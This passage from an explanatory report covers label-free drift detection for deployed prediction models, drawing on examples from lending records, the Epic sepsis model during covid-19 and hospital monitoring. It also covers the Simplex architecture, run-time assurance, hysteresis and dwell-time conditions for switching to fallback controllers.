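where p_i is the probability of answer i. A prediction of 90% repay and 10% default has an entropy of 0.33, and one of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67. A KS test then compares the entropies of old and new cases. If many more applicants now fall near 60%, the detector raises an alarm even if no single feature has changed much.

This ignores input changes that don't affect the model's certainty, many of which are harmless. But it can also miss harmful changes, because a model can be confidently wrong. If the loan model treats a short credit history with no missed payments as a sign of safety, the young applicants from the advertising campaign could get confident predictions of repayment and still default.

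### Disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar cases, where the training data constrain their answers, but may differ on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement-based detectors search for a model that performs well on the old data but contradicts the deployed model on many new cases. If they find one, the old data are no longer enough to determine the right answers for the new cases.

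Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2023, trains a network to disagree with the deployed model on the new cases while still agreeing with it on the training data. The operator has to keep the training data available and train a network for each check, which may be impractical for a hospital with confidential records.

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) avoids both requirements. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues describe it in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. It has three stages:

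1. **Train.** The operator trains the model on labelled data with a *Bayesian last layer*. An ordinary last layer gives each possible answer a single score. The Bayesian one gives it a bell curve of plausible scores.
2. **Calibrate.** D3M draws a batch of cases that were not used in training and records the model's own answers. It then draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the bell curves. For each set, it calculates the share of cases that differ from the model's answers, and it keeps the highest share. It repeats this for 1,000 batches and stores the 1,000 results.
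3. **Deploy.** D3M calculates the highest disagreement rate for each new batch in the same way. It raises an alarm if the rate reaches a high quantile of the stored results, such as the 90th percentile for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

For a small example, take batches of ten loan applications and only three alternative sets of answers:

| Batch | Set A differs on | Set B differs on | Set C differs on | Highest rate |
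|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out old cases | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 30% |
| New cases | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 50% |

D3M adds the 30% to its stored results. If 90% of those results are below 40%, the threshold is 40% and the new batch triggers an alarm. D3M uses no outcomes in this comparison and no longer needs the training data.

D3M also depends on the model's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues found that answers drawn from the last layer alone mostly agreed with the model, so they added a step that picks each answer at random according to its probability. If a draw gives 90% to "repay" and 10% to "default", D3M picks "default" one time in ten. Disagreement therefore rises when the model becomes less certain, and D3M may raise no alarm when the model is confidently wrong.

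The proof for D3M shows that it can also fail when the models that are accurate enough on the old data can disagree with the deployed model at least as much on old cases as on new ones. D3M then detects harmful drift hardly more often than it raises false alarms. This is more likely if the deployed model is poorly trained, because other models can then already disagree with it more on old cases.

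### How D3M and its rivals performed

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes in data known to make models less accurate. They applied a heart-disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. They applied an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to CIFAR-10.1, a new set collected to match it closely. They also applied a cancer detector trained on tissue slides from three hospitals to slides from another hospital in the Camelyon17 collection. The table gives the share of batches of 50 unlabelled cases that triggered an alarm, with the permitted false-alarm rate set at 10%.

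| Method | What it compares | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier two-sample test | Inputs | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | Inputs | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Deep ensemble | Confidence | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | Disagreement | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | Disagreement | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The methods that compare inputs did worst on CIFAR-10.1. The new photographs look much like the old ones, so these methods had little difference to detect, even though classifiers make more errors on the new photographs. On heart disease, the classifier two-sample test did best, probably because the patient groups are easy to tell apart. It would have detected drift just as often if the model had performed well on the new patients.

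Detectron beat D3M on two of the three tests at this batch size. With ten cases, D3M did better on heart disease (38% against 24%) and slightly better on CIFAR-10.1 (40% against 37%), but worse on Camelyon17 (89% against 97%). With 200 cases, D3M detected at least 99% of harmful batches on all three tests. A hospital that sees 50 relevant patients a week would need four weeks to collect a batch that size.

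D3M's results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. On heart disease with 50 cases, its detection rate averaged 69% across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. An operator who trained D3M once could therefore get a monitor that catches nearly every harmful batch, or one that catches little more than a third. With 20 cases, the average was 25% and the standard deviation 28 points. The paper reports much smaller spreads for the other methods, but nearly all of them equal the variation expected by chance in 100 trials of a single detector, so they may not reflect differences between training runs.

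Another test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals in the GEMINI database. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, and D3M checked batches of 200 patients.

In the first comparison, the model was trained on the hospitals' records up to 2017 and tested on patients from successive half-years until the end of 2021. Its performance hardly fell, so the drift was benign, and D3M raised few false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues report that several detectors based on distances between distributions raised many alarms on the same records.

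To test a harmful drift, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then gradually mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger group. The model's performance fell as the share of older patients grew, and D3M and the other methods all detected this. The age test therefore confirms that D3M can detect a large harmful change, but its advantage over simpler detectors appears only in the results on benign drift over time.

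### Real data streams

The tests of D3M and DriftLens used separate batches, and the researchers knew which were clean and which had drifted. In a real data stream, usually nobody knows whether or when drift began.

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) compared detectors on real streams. They found 61 publications and excluded 51. Of those, 21 described detectors that needed labels at some stage, and another 12 gave neither pseudocode nor mathematical definitions to build the detector from. Three of the remaining ten detectors were too slow or depended on chance, so the researchers tested the other seven on 11 streams.

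Only one of the 11 streams had known drift times. For the others, Lukats and colleagues used indirect measures, such as the accuracy of a classifier that responds to the detector's alarms. Such a measure can favour detectors that fire often, because every alarm gives the classifier another chance to learn from fresh data. Depending on the measure, the study recommends one of three detectors:

- Discriminative Drift Detector, which trains a classifier to separate old cases from new ones.
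- Image-Based Drift Detector, which uses the mean squared difference between two windows.
- Semi-Parametric Log-Likelihood, which models the old data as a mixture of bell curves and measures how poorly the new data fit.

All of them need a window size, and none of the papers that Lukats and colleagues reviewed explains how to choose it.

More recent benchmarks add drift artificially. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) starts from seven real streams and adds four kinds of drift, each in a sudden and a gradual version. The drift times are therefore known exactly, and the data keep much of the irregularity of real streams. One kind swaps class labels without changing the inputs, which makes it pure concept drift.

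Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, describe a way to study concept drift before deployment. They fit a causal model to existing data, change the strength of one relation by a chosen percentage and generate new cases with known answers. The smallest change that pushes accuracy below an acceptable level is the classifier's *breaking point*. The lender could weaken the link between income and repayment in steps of 5% and find that its model fails at 35%. This would show which relations are worth checking with a small, regular sample of true labels, but not when the link weakens in real life. The method depends on the causal model matching the real process closely enough.

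### Tuning, false alarms and delay

Operators who install one of these detectors will probably get worse results than those in the benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings separately for each batch size, partly by maximizing the detection rate on the same drift they used for their reported results. Operators can't do this because they don't know what the next drift will look like. Nguyen and colleagues also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on held-out data. Operators could do the same, since this requires only data from before deployment.

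Comparisons can also be misleading when detectors have different false-alarm rates. *What Changed?* (2026) first ran its detectors with their default settings, then tried to adjust each one so that it raised no alarms on streams without drift. No setting achieved this for two well-known detectors that use true labels to track a model's errors. A third detector, which also used true labels, needed a threshold so high that it missed every drift in one simulated stream, and a fourth label-based detector still missed 60% of the drifts in that stream.

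Benchmarks also contain far more drift than most live systems. Suppose the lender checks one batch a week and harmful drift affects two weeks in 100. At D3M's CIFAR-10.1 rates, the lender would get about 1.5 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones over those 100 weeks, so only 13% of alarms would be correct. A 1% false-alarm rate would reduce the false alarms to about one. However, the three benchmark results all use a 10% false-alarm rate, so they don't show how many drifts D3M would catch at 1%.

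A score for separate batches doesn't measure how long drift goes undetected. If drift arrives all at once and each weekly batch has an independent 69% chance of raising an alarm, the first alarm comes after about a week and a half on average. At 36%, it takes nearly three weeks. Drift that builds up slowly takes longer to detect, since the first affected batches contain only a few cases of the new kind.

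Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, include delay in their score. An alarm counts as correct if it comes within a fixed number of cases after the drift begins. Further alarms in that period count as repeats, and any alarm outside it is false. The score is

share of drifts detected × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − average delay / longest permitted delay),

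where the share of false alarms leaves out repeats. A detector that finds eight of ten drifts, with 20% false alarms and an average delay of a quarter of the limit, scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48.

The ten detectors in this benchmark use labels, but the results also matter for label-free monitoring because they show that the ranking of detectors can depend on the model being monitored. On one stream, measured with an older score that rewards quick detection and few false alarms, the detector DDM scored 29.6 and the detector CUSUM scored 14.2 when monitoring a simple probabilistic model. With a decision tree instead, DDM fell to 1.1 and CUSUM rose to 40.4. A lender that replaces its model may therefore have to choose its detector again.

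Iovine and colleagues also found that detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift across their 16 data sets. An advertising campaign that brings in young applicants over several months would be one of the harder cases.

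## Evidence from credit, hospital and supply-chain records

Researchers usually know what changed in a benchmark because they chose or created the drift. Records from real prediction systems also contain ordinary change, much of it gradual and some of it harmless. Researchers can replay these records to see how often a monitor would have raised an alarm, and they can sometimes check whether the model was making more errors.

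### Eleven years of consumer loans

Solozobov replayed 1.37 million loans from the US platform Lending Club, covering 2008 to 2018. He trained a logistic regression model on the 2008 loans to predict default, then left it unchanged and ran four label-free monitors on the loans from each of the next ten years.

Two of the monitors use the Population Stability Index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each band with its reference share. If applicants split 50/50 between a low-risk and a high-risk band in 2008 and 70/30 in a later year, then

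PSI = (0.7 − 0.5) · ln(0.7 / 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) · ln(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

That is just under the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, which Solozobov raised to 0.25 for credit.

| Monitor | What it measures | Threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature PSI | Change in inputs such as income and credit score | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Score PSI | Change in the model's estimates | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| Entropy | Uncertainty of the predictions | 0.5 | 1/4 |
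| Confidence | KS distance between old and new confidence levels | 0.15 | 1/4 |

The combined score adds up the weights of the monitors that are above their thresholds. It reached its maximum in 2012 without any artificial drift:

| Year | Default rate | Feature PSI | Score PSI | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13% | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| 2011 | 15% | 1.40 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| 2012 | 16% | 1.65 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
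| 2013 | 16% | 1.89 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 2018 | 25% | 1.96 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

These changes are very large. With only two bands, a split would have to move from 50/50 to about 98/2 to give a PSI of 1.87. Borrowers and lending standards changed a great deal over the decade, and Solozobov compared every year with 2008. A monitor adds its full weight to the combined score once it passes its threshold and adds nothing more if it rises further, so from 2012 the score could not reflect any further deterioration.

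Solozobov then added artificial drift to the same records. To simulate covariate drift, he added random noise to three inputs, including income and the debt-to-income ratio. The noise grew from 0.3 standard deviations in 2009 to 2 in 2013 and stayed there. It raised feature PSI by up to 1.84 and score PSI by up to 0.92 compared with the same year without noise. The combined score changed only in 2011, when the noise pushed score PSI over its threshold a year early.

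In 2013, the noise raised feature PSI from 1.89 to 1.94, while the entropy and confidence readings fell slightly. A lender using these monitors would find the noise much harder to notice, because it would have no clean copy of the year's data for comparison and could not tell from a PSI of 1.94 alone that the data were corrupted.

To simulate pure concept drift, Solozobov flipped between 3% and 25% of the default labels and left the inputs alone. The monitors use only the inputs and a fixed model's predictions, so their readings should not have changed, and none did. This confirms that no labels had leaked into the monitors, but it doesn't show how often real concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged.

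The evaluation also doesn't track the model's accuracy, so we can't tell which of the ten years of alarms reflected harmful drift and which reflected benign drift. The default rate had doubled to 27% by 2017, which suggests that the 2008 model underestimated risk, though it may still have ranked borrowers well. The same monitors recorded a feature PSI below 0.07 throughout 182 days of online-fraud data. A lender that updated its model and reference data every year would probably see smaller readings than those in the table.

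### Concept drift in a simulated survey

Lafrance and colleagues used their causal simulation to imitate concept drift by weakening one specific relation, a less crude method than flipping labels at random. Their data came from a survey on mental health in technology workplaces, and their classifier predicted whether a respondent had sought treatment. The classifier relied most on whether mental-health problems interfered with the person's work. The simulation weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps, down to half its original strength, to represent people who still reported such problems but increasingly turned to self-help.

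Precision, the share of predicted treatment-seekers who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. It dropped below the chosen limit of 0.70 when the link had weakened by about 35%, although this figure ranged from 21% to 44% across repeated simulations.

None of the label-free monitors gave a reliable alarm. The one that measured how well a compressed summary of the old data described the new cases never fired. KS tests on the three most influential inputs found no significant change. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, exceeded its threshold for at least one of the 22 inputs in 14 of the 21 samples. The first of these alarms came when the link had weakened by only 5% and precision was still 0.78. The simulation kept the input distribution constant, so these alarms came from sampling noise, and similar ones would also occur in months when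 nothing was wrong.

Lafrance and colleagues also simulated a monitor that uses labels and fires when precision has fallen by more than five percentage points. At 300 cases a day, the simulation covers about 35 days.

| Label delay | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Day 10 |
| One week | Day 17 |
| One month | None within the simulation |
| One year | None within the simulation |

With a delay of a year, the classifier would judge about 110,000 people before the first label from the period of drift arrived.

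Lafrance and colleagues weakened the links for the five most influential inputs, one at a time. Only work interference had a breaking point before its link fell to half strength, so that link is the first to check with any labels the operator can obtain.

### Significant changes that did no harm

Labels for sales forecasts arrive within days, so operators can check whether drift alarms coincide with larger errors. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) reports this check for three retail data sets in March 2022. The models predicted each product's average daily sales at each location over a week.

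Every KS test detected a statistically significant change, but the forecasts did not get meaningfully worse. The tests were so sensitive because the data sets were huge. With N cases in each window, a KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the distance exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/N), which shrinks as N grows.

| Cases in each window | Smallest significant distance |
|---|---|
| 400, as in the lender's weekly check | 0.096 |
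| 332,000, as in the smallest retail data set | 0.0033 |
| 13.5 million, as in the largest | 0.0005 |

On March 20, the predictions in the smallest data set were at a distance of 0.065 from those at training time. That is almost 20 times the alarm threshold for 332,000 cases, but with 400 cases the lender's test would not have found it significant. Singh's simulations showed that noise alone set off PSI alarms in small windows. In very large windows, a significance test can raise an alarm over a real change that is too small to matter.

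Eck and colleagues therefore also reported the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap. For data grouped into bands, it is the sum of √(old share × new share) across the bands, and it equals 1 if the shares haven't changed. A move from 50/50 to 70/30 gives 0.98. More data make the coefficient more precise but don't by themselves lower it towards an alarm level. The operator still has to decide how low it may fall, which Eck and colleagues left to future work.

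The study's records covered only one to three and a half weeks per data set, and the forecasts stayed accurate throughout. The study is therefore good evidence that the tests raise needless alarms, but it can't show whether they would have caught a failing model.

### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 20 minutes, it gives the patient a new score from 0 to 100. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

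In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the patients who would trigger an alert at that threshold before and after each hospital's first covid-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Weeks from first covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
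| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| +2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| +3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| +5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Alerts rose by 43% between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the drop in patients alone would have raised alerts as a share of patients from 9% to 14%. The extra 410 alerts account for the rest of the rise to 21%.

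A simple monitor with two bands, for patients with and without an alert, could have missed this, because PSI would have been only 0.10 in the third week and 0.14 in the fifth, both below the usual threshold of 0.2. The share of patients with an alert would have been a better signal than the number of alerts. After two weeks, the share had risen by more than half and the number by only 9%.

Nurses at Michigan noticed the problem and reported a volume of alerts that felt "untenable", Karandeep Singh recalled in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Singh headed the hospital committee that oversees clinical AI. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first covid-19 patient arrived.

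The published accounts differ on whether the model had become less accurate. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, in addition to the obvious change in patients. Wong and colleagues, whose paper shares an author, Singh, with the 2021 paper, did not measure accuracy, and they note that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. The claim that the alerts had become less accurate therefore rests on the committee's judgement, and the counts can't confirm it.

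Neither paper names a replacement model. Clinicians presumably fell back on their own judgement, which they had always used alongside the alerts. Researchers later had the model's scores for adult stays up to December 2020, so it may have kept running after the alerts stopped.

### A fault that predated the drift

The hospital probably lost little early warning by pausing the alerts. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, mostly before the pandemic. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

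| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores it produced after clinicians had begun to act, and its earlier scores were no better than guessing.

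A drift monitor would not have found this fault. It compares a model with its own past, so it detects no change if the model is poor at launch and stays equally poor. To discover the problem, the hospital needed labels and had to choose carefully which scores to count.

### Alert fatigue

When most alerts are false, staff begin to ignore even the correct ones, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that, even before the pandemic, a Michigan patient who triggered an alert had only a 12% chance of having sepsis. At that rate, staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. The model also missed 67% of sepsis cases in that 2018–2019 study, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

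At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. If that rate is the same for correct and false alerts, staff using a model that flags a third of sepsis cases will acknowledge alerts for only about 4% of all sepsis cases.

Late alerts add to the burden without helping. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in two county emergency departments in 2023, half of the model's alerts came at or after the onset of sepsis, and only 7.6% were correct within a six-hour window.

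Drift alarms can also cause alarm fatigue. In the Lending Club replay, the combined score was rated "critical" every year from 2011 to 2018, so a model committee would learn little from another "critical" rating.

### Hospital monitoring since the pandemic

Finlayson and colleagues recommend combining statistical checks with reports from clinicians. In their checklist, they advise hospital committees to track events that commonly cause drift, such as new laboratory tests, software updates, hospital mergers and changes in diagnostic codes. Clinicians should report predictions that conflict with their judgement. Some causes are predictable enough for a planned switch, and the authors suggest using different models at different times of year for seasonal diseases. None of this requires outcome labels, though the committees should also measure accuracy when labels become available.

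In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran a label-free monitor on the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The records came from the GEMINI database, which the D3M test also used. The monitored model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. The monitor used MMD to compare the model's outputs on earlier and new patients.

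When the researchers compared all pandemic patients with earlier ones, the monitor detected no significant change. With a 14-day rolling window, it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Averaging over several months can hide a short disturbance, so the window length can determine whether the monitor raises an alarm.

Some changes made the model perform worse for particular groups of patients. At one hospital, the numbers of two common blood tests changed, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. When two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive heart test, the monitor detected no shift. A committee that knew only about the new equipment would have had trouble guessing which change mattered.

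Subasri and colleagues also used the monitor's alarms to trigger retraining on recent patients, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. They report that it raised the AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. The improvement is more credible than its reported size, which is hard to believe. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses in the overall test.

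The retraining used outcome labels, even though the alarms did not. Labels for death within two weeks are available quickly, while the lender would wait months or years for its outcome labels. The study was also a replay of old records, so it didn't test whether hospital staff would respond to the alarms or how a retrained model would affect patients.

Epic has since updated its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the second version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays across four US health systems. The updated model still produced many false alerts, and its accuracy varied widely between institutions. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and silence some alerts.

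These accuracy figures depend heavily on whether researchers count each patient once or count every prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. When they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of positive predictions were correct. When they counted every score separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of positive predictions were correct. A hospital that tracked only the per-patient figures could conclude that the model was working well even though nearly all of its individual positive predictions were wrong.

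## Proofs and simulations of when to switch

After a drift alarm, the lender has to decide whether to switch, how soon, and when to switch back. Control engineers face the same decision with aircraft and robots. They can measure a machine's condition many times a second, and under certain assumptions they can prove that a switch will come in time. The lender can't measure its model's error rate that way because labels arrive late, so it has to use an upper limit on that rate, calculated from a few labels.

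### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a way to use a controller that nobody has proved safe. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, summarises it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

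- an unverified controller that performs well, such as a neural network
- a simple controller that engineers have verified
- a decision module that lets the unverified controller run, but switches to the simple one while recovery is still possible

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, one slow but verified and the other fast but unverified. The system runs the fast program and checks that the result is sorted. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. A small verified component stops the fast program from adding, changing or deleting items, so the final list is correct even if the fast program has many errors.

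A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it was right. Sha's solution is to check only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the system carries out the command.

For example, a cart drives towards a wall at up to 2 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. From full speed, it needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. If the decision module checks the distance every tenth of a second, the cart can travel up to 0.2 metres between checks. The module must therefore apply the brakes whenever the cart is less than 1.2 metres from the wall. At greater distances, it can accept any command from the neural network.

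*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller doesn't have to do the complex one's job, only keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. Braking, for example, prevents the cart from crashing even though it doesn't get the cart to its destination. The Boeing 777 has a more capable fallback, a controller based on the older Boeing 747 that is simpler than the 777's new, complex control software. Sha writes that the aircraft should stay within the conditions this fallback can handle. *GURU* (2026) applies the same pattern to AI agents in engineering work, with validated solvers as the fallback and a rules engine as the decision module.

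### What the guarantee requires

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software. The simple controller must run on time. It must also work correctly despite every fault the engineers have agreed to guard against.

Simplex also depends on correctly calculating when recovery is possible. If the floor is wet and the cart can slow down only half as quickly, it needs 2 metres to stop, so braking at 1.2 metres is too late. A faulty distance sensor could also cause a crash. Simplex protects against a bad controller, but not against changes in the machine or its surroundings that the engineers did not account for.

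Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. In one, a small neural network balanced a pendulum upright, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The decision module calculated an instability index,

xᵀPx,

where x lists the pendulum's two angles and their speeds, and P is a matrix chosen so that the fallback can recover whenever the index is below 1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the module switched to the fallback, which steadied it, and then returned control to the network.

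A full guarantee would require the module to predict the index one step ahead, as in the cart example. Nesti and colleagues used the current value instead to save computing time. They considered this safe enough in practice because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the pendulum never became unrecoverable in their experiments. They also varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5% and found no unrecoverable state inside the region, although they note that such sampling can't prove there are none.

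### Tests on robots and aircraft

The other system was a rover that a neural network drove along a corridor. The decision module limited the rover's speed near obstacles and stopped it if they came too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the module sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds, the time between two distance readings. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the module slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

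Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They argue that the small zones are enough because the network never commands a speed above 1 metre per second. Protection at the sides therefore depends partly on the untrusted network, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit.

Aerospace engineers call this kind of protection *run-time assurance*. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a version on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their system calculates whether a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, could still keep the aircraft within its limits. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

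command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the remaining safety margin, and β sets how late the system intervenes. With β = 1, the backup's weight is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% at a margin of 0. The pilot therefore feels a gradual correction instead of a sudden switch.

In September 2024, the aircraft made five flights covering 14 test scenarios. In some, the pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude or position. Singletary and colleagues report that the system passed all 14. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, with a limit of 4 g, the measured force exceeded the permitted range by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay.

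Even if the 14 scenarios had been a random sample of flying conditions, passing all of them would not rule out a failure rate as high as 19% with 95% confidence. The case for the system therefore rests mainly on the proof, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The flights suggest that these simplifications did little harm in the conditions tested. A human piloted every flight, so the flights don't show how the system would perform with an AI pilot.

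Other runtime protection has been less effective. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that on the hardest-hit type of mission, a learned flight policy completed 7 of 36 runs without a runtime shield and 19 or 20 with one. Across all mission types, the shielded policy completed 94 of 180 runs, so a policy that often fails can still do so with a shield.

The lender can't copy the Simplex guarantee. No sensor measures the model's current error rate, nobody has proved that the old scorecard is safe, and switching can't undo bad loans already made. The lender can still use what control engineers have learned about switching too often.

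### Chattering and hysteresis

Engineers call repeated switching near a threshold *chattering*. The remedy already suggested for the lender's PSI, a lower threshold for returning, is called *hysteresis*.

| Reading | One threshold at 0.50 | Enter at 0.55, leave at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | Main model | Main model |
| 0.52 | Fallback | Main model |
| 0.48 | Main model | Main model |
| 0.53 | Fallback | Main model |
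| 0.47 | Main model | Main model |

The single threshold causes four switches and the pair causes none. But with the pair, a lasting rise to 0.53 would never trigger the fallback. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the usual noise in the readings, but a wider gap also delays the response to real drift. Nesti and colleagues used a very wide gap for the pendulum, entering fallback at an index of 1 and leaving at 0.1.

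Hysteresis doesn't prevent a slower cycle in which the fallback restores safety, the main controller takes over again and the same fault returns. The rover avoided this because a person had to acknowledge each emergency stop before the neural network could drive again.

### Switching between two stable controllers

Switching frequently between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable on its own. Suppose a machine has a position error and a speed error. At each step, controller A halves both errors but adds twice the old speed error to the position error. Controller B halves both but adds twice the old position error to the speed error.

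If the speed error starts at 1 and A runs alone, the position error goes from 0 to 2, 2, 1.5 and 1, and then shrinks towards zero. If the two controllers alternate, the errors grow:

| Step | Controller | Position error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | A | 9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | B | 4.5 | 19.1 |

Each controller makes one error larger for a while before bringing it down. If the system switches during that time, the other controller amplifies the enlarged error. If each controller runs for at least five steps at a time, both errors shrink towards zero.

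João Hespanha and Stephen Morse published a general condition for this in 1999. For each controller, engineers need a measure of the total error, called a *Lyapunov function*, that shrinks at a rate of at least λ while that controller runs. The measures differ between controllers, so the value can jump by up to a factor of μ at each switch. The system is stable if the number of switches in any period of length T is at most

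N₀ + T / τ, with τ > ln μ / λ.

τ is the *average dwell time*, roughly the average time between switches, and N₀ allows for an occasional burst of quick switches. If the error measure shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per second and can jump fourfold at a switch, τ must exceed ln 4 / 0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. With a switch every four seconds, the measure is multiplied by at most e⁻² × 4 = 0.54 from one switch to the next, so it shrinks. With a switch every two seconds, the factor could be as high as 1.47, so the condition no longer guarantees stability, although the system might still be stable.

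The lender has no such equations for its models, so it can't calculate a dwell time in weeks, but a minimum time between switches is still sensible. If the monitor uses the model's scores, a window that spans a switch mixes the outputs of two models. The lender should wait until the window contains only cases from after the switch before it acts on another reading.

### Drift2Act

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, published in March 2026, describe a system called Drift2Act that chooses a response to drift. At each step, one new case arrives and the system does the following:

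1. It computes signals by comparing the last 256 inputs with 2,048 inputs from an early period without drift.
2. It updates its belief about the type of drift, as a set of probabilities for no drift, covariate drift, concept drift and drift in one subgroup.
3. It obtains labels for a small random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the error rate.
4. If the limit is 20% or less, it chooses a cheap response. It can do nothing, recalibrate the model's confidence, adjust the model to the new unlabelled inputs or request more labels.
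5. If the limit is above 20%, it hands cases to a fallback such as human review and schedules a return to an earlier version of the model. If it has made such a return within the last 400 steps, it retrains the model instead, provided that the last retraining was at least 800 steps ago.

The waiting periods in the last step are called *cooldowns*. They serve the same purpose as a minimum dwell time but apply only to the most disruptive actions. The fallback can start immediately.

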